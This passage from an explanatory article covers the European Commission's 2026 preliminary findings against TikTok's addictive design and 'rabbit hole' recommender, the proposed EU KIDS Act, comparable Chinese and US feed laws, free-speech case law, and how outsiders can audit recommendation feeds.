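Article 40 lets researchers ask for data that is already public, such as view counts. Since 29 October 2025, approved researchers can also apply through a national regulator for internal data. Examples in the EU's rules include data used to personalize recommendations and the results of tests on new features. Access to public data hasn't worked well. *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) notes that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found problems with researchers' access to data on TikTok and other platforms.

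### Three findings against TikTok in 2026

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. It issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026, each about a different part of the service.

The first came on 6 February and concerned addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender among the features at issue. The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because people can easily dismiss them, and its parental controls ineffective because they require extra time and skill from parents. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* lists the changes the Commission wanted, including disabling infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting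 the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

The second, on 24 July, concerned minors' accounts (IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026)). A minor can make an account public, and TikTok can then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user through the For You feed. The European Commission wants TikTok to make minors' videos visible by default only to people they have accepted, and to stop recommending those videos to others. This would in effect move minors' posts from the interest graph back to the social graph.

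The November findings deal with the recommender itself. The Commission says TikTok recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image, and that this "rabbit hole effect" can harm mental health. It preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the risk or taken effective measures against it. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called the findings EU regulators' first direct challenge to the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform.

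Investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as videos from the "what I eat in a day" trend, which kept the case separate from disputes about removing content. One such video may be harmless, so the Commission's argument depends on what happens when a vulnerable person sees hundreds of them.

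The Commission also found that TikTok's own remedies don't work well enough. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and pressing "Not Interested" stops working after a while. According to the press release, the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something (Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026)).

The finding about refreshing is plausible. Judging by how quickly automated accounts' feeds narrowed in earlier audits, someone whose habits hadn't changed could rebuild an old profile within days.

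The finding about the button is harder to assess because officials are keeping the details of their tests secret so that platforms can't game them. In the Northeastern University test, the button kept working while accounts went on pressing it, but some rejected topics came back when accounts started watching them again. Outsiders can't tell whether the Commission's testers also went back to watching, in which case the two results agree, or whether the button lost its effect while they were still pressing it, which would be a more serious fault.

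TikTok said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how the platform works. It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience".

TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) says a fine could come in 2027. But these cases have no fixed deadlines, past fines have been far below the maximum, and the Commission says it would rather get the problem fixed than impose a penalty. The Commission is separately investigating similar effects on Facebook and Instagram.

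### Dispersion and the users who went without it

TikTok's main countermeasure is *dispersion*, which it applies to "Concentrated Content", its term for videos that don't break the rules but may cause problems when someone sees many of them. When the ranking would produce a series of these videos on one theme, a dispersion model avoids recommending them one after another.

Isola examines how TikTok's 2025 risk report evaluates this measure and finds two gaps. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It also gives little information about what people see after a first video on a sensitive theme, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

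TikTok nonetheless rates harm from "Online Engagement Risks" as likely and its severity as medium-high. It rates the overall risk as medium-high before countermeasures and medium afterwards. These ratings also cover other problems, including long hours of use and dangerous challenges, so they don't measure the risk from repetition alone.

The evidence for the lower rating includes the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion applies to videos TikTok leaves up. TikTok could remove every prohibited video and still show someone fifty permitted ones about feeling hopeless, so removal figures don't show whether dispersion works.

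TikTok seems to have had much better evidence. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on an internal review that found TikTok had withheld some safety changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. According to Martin, the changes were meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded answers from TikTok the same month Bloomberg published its report.

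Platforms often use control groups because a before-and-after comparison can mislead. If sad videos fall by 20% after a change, the change may have caused the drop, or creators may have posted fewer of them that month. A control group separates the two explanations. If $S_1$ is the average number of sensitive videos seen by people with the protection and $S_0$ the average among people without it, the protection's effect is

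$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{S_1}{S_0}$$

If people with the protection saw 12 such videos a week and the control group saw 20, the reduction would be 40%. The risk report's evidence on dispersion does not include a figure of this kind.

A short test on a small group may be the only way to learn whether an uncertain safety feature helps. The case for withholding the feature from a control group weakens as evidence grows that it helps, and as the group gets larger. A platform with as many users as TikTok could detect a large effect by withholding the feature from far fewer than 10% of them. It could also exclude minors, or end the test for anyone whose feed began to fill with such videos. The reporting shows that TikTok was able to compare users with and without protection, but it doesn't establish that the withheld changes would have saved Nasca's life.

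### Recommending without viewing time

The Commission suggested several changes in November. TikTok could rely more on explicit preferences, disable viewing time as an indicator, make controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly. Disabling viewing time would be the most drastic of these, and TikTok could carry it out more or less thoroughly, because viewing affects a recommender in at least three places:

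| Where viewing enters | What TikTok would have to change |
|---|---|
| The ranking score | Stop giving points for expected seconds or completions |
| The user's history | Remove watch times and completions from the records the model reads |
| Training | Stop using views to learn which people and videos belong together |

Changing only the ranking score would leave much of the profile intact. Suppose Dana has watched forty hospital videos to the end without liking any of them. Even if watch time added nothing to the score, the model could still use that history to predict that she was likely to share the forty-first, and therefore rank it first.

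Outsiders could test for this without access to the algorithm by running pairs of accounts that never like, follow, comment or search. In each pair, one account would watch every woodworking video to the end while the other swiped past all of them. If viewing didn't count, the two feeds would differ no more than the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically. The test would need a lot of pairs because even accounts that behave identically see many different posts.

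Without data on viewing time, TikTok would learn more slowly. If Dana watches 90 videos a day and likes one in twenty, she gives only four or five likes a day, so TikTok might need weeks to detect a taste it now detects in days. A new user with specialized interests would notice the difference most.

A feed based on explicit signals could still become harmful. The Commission describes TikTok treating both likes and views as signs of interest in weight-loss videos. Somebody with an eating disorder might like those videos, follow their creators and type a request for more. Explicit signals help people who watch videos against their better judgment, but they don't protect people who ask for videos that harm them. For those people, TikTok would still need a limit based on the content.

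### The EU's proposal for minors

The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Article 10 would apply a similar principle to everyone under 18, with four obligations set out by Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*:

- Platforms must give the most weight to preferences that the user has stated.
- They must turn off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit signals from a minor's behavior.
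- They must not use personal data collected outside the service.
- They must not recommend content that puts minors' privacy, safety or security at risk, including when the risk comes from repetition.

Platforms would also have to evaluate their recommenders by quality, safety and mental-health outcomes. Martin describes the proposal as a ban on relying *solely* on engagement signals. Rijo's description of Article 10 is stricter, though the words "by default" seem to allow the implicit signals to be switched back on.

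According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), EU guidelines from July 2025 already advise platforms to avoid implicit signals for minors unless using them is in the child's best interests, and to use survey answers and topic choices instead. The KIDS Act would be binding, unlike these guidelines.

The proposal could affect adults too. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the protections apply to every user unless the platform has established that the person is over 18. Dana, an adult who works as a nurse, could therefore start with a teenager's feed and have to confirm her age before TikTok used her viewing to recommend videos. Adults would get a feed without profiling by default, at least for a while, but platforms would have to collect evidence of age from those who want to keep their current feed.

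Article 6 treats interest-graph recommendation as a risk factor. It bars children under 15 from opening their own accounts on services with any of five features: recommendations based on profiling, recommendations of content from outside a person's existing connections, livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, and design that encourages continuous use. An app that showed only posts from followed accounts would avoid the first two, but many such apps would still have at least one of the others.

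Guardians could open restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, with a limit of one hour a day. The limit would reduce exposure, but a feed could still narrow within a few one-hour sessions, so Article 10 would still be needed.

Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the proposal regulates almost exclusively the design of services, not their content. Member states have traditionally judged content themselves. Rules on defaults and recommenders don't depend on each country's view of what is unsuitable for children, so the EU can base them on its powers over the internal market.

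The proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Parliament may want to go further, since one of its committees had already called for a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors and an end to recommending content to them based on profiling (SCL, *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures*).

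### China's switch and America's "addictive feed" laws

Since 1 March 2022, China's rules on algorithmic recommendation have required providers to offer users either an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Providers must act on the user's choice immediately. They must also let users select or delete the tags that describe their characteristics.

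As written, that last rule comes close to making an inferred profile as easy to edit as a follow list. If Dana's profile contained the tag "cancer", she could delete it. But a modern recommender can represent the same interest in an embedding without naming it, and deleting the tag wouldn't change the embedding. The Chinese rules also help the state control information. They require providers to promote officially approved values, and providers whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

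In the United States, New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Both laws broadly define such a feed as one that selects or ranks users' posts based on information associated with the viewer or the viewer's device, and both exempt posts from accounts the viewer has asked to see. A 15-year-old could therefore scroll through followed accounts in chronological order but would need a parent's consent for a For You feed.

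New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state attorney general finalizes the rules, and a draft appeared in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court ruled on the first major challenge to California's law, leaving most of it in force but blocking a provision on like counts. Google, Meta and TikTok then filed their own lawsuits against the law. From 1 January 2027, California's law will also require platforms to determine which users are minors.

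TikTok also reached a settlement in Alabama shortly before the Commission's November findings. Commission officials told reporters that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their case.

### Whether a feed is speech

Technology companies object that laws like California's restrict free speech. The US Supreme Court gave that argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it said that a platform engages in protected expression if it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. But the court did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". The simplest interest-graph feed fits that description, because it shows each person whatever they are likely to watch without applying any content standards of the platform's own.

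TikTok's actual feed is a harder case because it also applies rules about content. Dispersion is one of these rules because TikTok has to decide which themes are risky when many videos about them appear in a row. This safety measure could therefore strengthen TikTok's claim that its feed expresses an editorial judgment.

Treating recommendations as a platform's own expression can also expose the platform to liability. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah Anderson, died attempting a dangerous challenge that had appeared in the girl's For You feed. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, and a trial court dismissed the case on that ground. An appeals court revived much of it, reasoning that the law didn't protect TikTok's recommendation because it was the company's own expression. The court noted that the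 result might have been different if the child had found the video through a search. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether TikTok was responsible for the death.

Other courts may not follow that reasoning. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a different federal appeals court held that the same legal protection covered Facebook's algorithm. If recommendations are a platform's own speech, the platform has a stronger defense against laws that restrict feeds but may be liable for what it recommends. If they are the speech of the people who made the videos, that defense is weaker, but the platform is less likely to be liable.

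The Commission says its case isn't about removing content. That partly answers the speech objection, but it is a weaker answer for an interest-graph app than for a follow-based one. Suppose a creator makes videos about recovering from an eating disorder. If a follow-based app stops recommending the videos, the creator's followers can still see them. On TikTok, where most views come from recommendations, the videos might stay online but lose nearly all their audience. A crude limit on "body image" content would then reduce the reach of people who are trying to help.

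### What can be checked from outside

Regulators and researchers can check a chronological feed of followed accounts without knowing how the company's software works. They can work out exactly what Dana's feed should contain from her follow list and the times of the posts, so they can tell that something has gone wrong if her cousin's photo is missing. They need her permission if the list is private.

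An inferred feed has no correct order that an outsider can work out in advance. If a hospital video appears, it may be there because Dana watched a similar one, because people like her did, or because the system was exploring. People with different kinds of access can answer different questions:

| Who is checking | What they can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The user | What the app showed and what they watched | What they would otherwise have seen |
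| Researchers with automated accounts | How the feed responds to scripted behavior | How often people behave that way |
| Researchers with donated records | What real people saw | Why the app showed it |
| Approved researchers under Article 40 | What the platform's own data and tests reveal | Whether the platform has other relevant data |
| The Commission | What internal documents, data and its own tests reveal | To the public, whether its confidential tests are sound |

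Automated accounts can measure outcomes, but detecting a modest change takes many of them. In the audit that ran 42 bots, the share of matching videos in the food bots' feeds had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If an outsider wanted to check whether a new safety rule had cut that share by $d$ points, the usual formula for the number of accounts needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

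Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and the two other numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The test needs about 40 accounts before the change and 40 after it to detect a drop of 10 points, or about 160 each time for a drop of 5 points. Running the old and new versions at the same time would be better than comparing different months, but only TikTok can do that, and it could get the answer from a control group within days.

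This is why internal access matters. One Commission official said the investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", but they had documents and data that no outside researcher could collect with bots.

Platforms object that such access can expose trade secrets. The concern is reasonable for model weights and source code, which competitors could copy and spammers could exploit, although X has published its weights and continued to operate. Article 40 lets a platform ask the regulator to change a researcher's request if answering it would reveal confidential information. But the most useful facts for overseeing a feed often reveal little about how its ranking model works. One example is the share of users who saw more than fifty videos about sadness in a week, with and without dispersion.

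The Commission's secrecy about its own tests creates a similar problem. It could publish old tests after replacing them, or let independent researchers repeat some of its tests in confidence.

### How much repetition is harmful

TikTok could also object that nobody has told it how many similar videos are too many. A Commission official spoke of chains of "hundreds or even thousands" of videos, which suggests a scale but doesn't set a limit. The answer probably varies between people, and it depends on what the limit counts. Here are three invented feeds of 100 videos each:

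| Feed | Sensitive videos | Longest run on one theme |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 about dieting | 20 |
| B | 20 about dieting | 1 |
| C | 10 each about dieting, body shape and exercise for weight loss | 1 |

Dispersion could turn feed A into feed B by placing four other videos between each diet video and the next. That breaks up the run of diet videos without reducing their number. Feed C contains even more material about weight, but it would pass a rule that treated the three themes separately.

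Even a fairly strict spacing rule allows a lot of exposure over time. If TikTok allowed one diet video in every ten, someone who watched 90 videos a day could see nine diet videos daily and almost 3,300 in a year. A limit on the total would prevent that, but it might also cut off someone looking for support.

These difficulties are a good reason not to write a single number into law, and they would make a large fine hard to justify if TikTok had seriously tried to measure the problem. They are a weaker excuse for not measuring it. Article 34 requires the platform to assess the risk, so TikTok can choose a definition, test it against how people say they feel after different sequences of videos, and revise it. A dispersion model needs a rule for when videos are too similar and too close together, so TikTok already has a working definition of excessive repetition. If TikTok published that rule,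 psychologists could debate whether the limit is too high, and researchers could check whether the feed stays within it.
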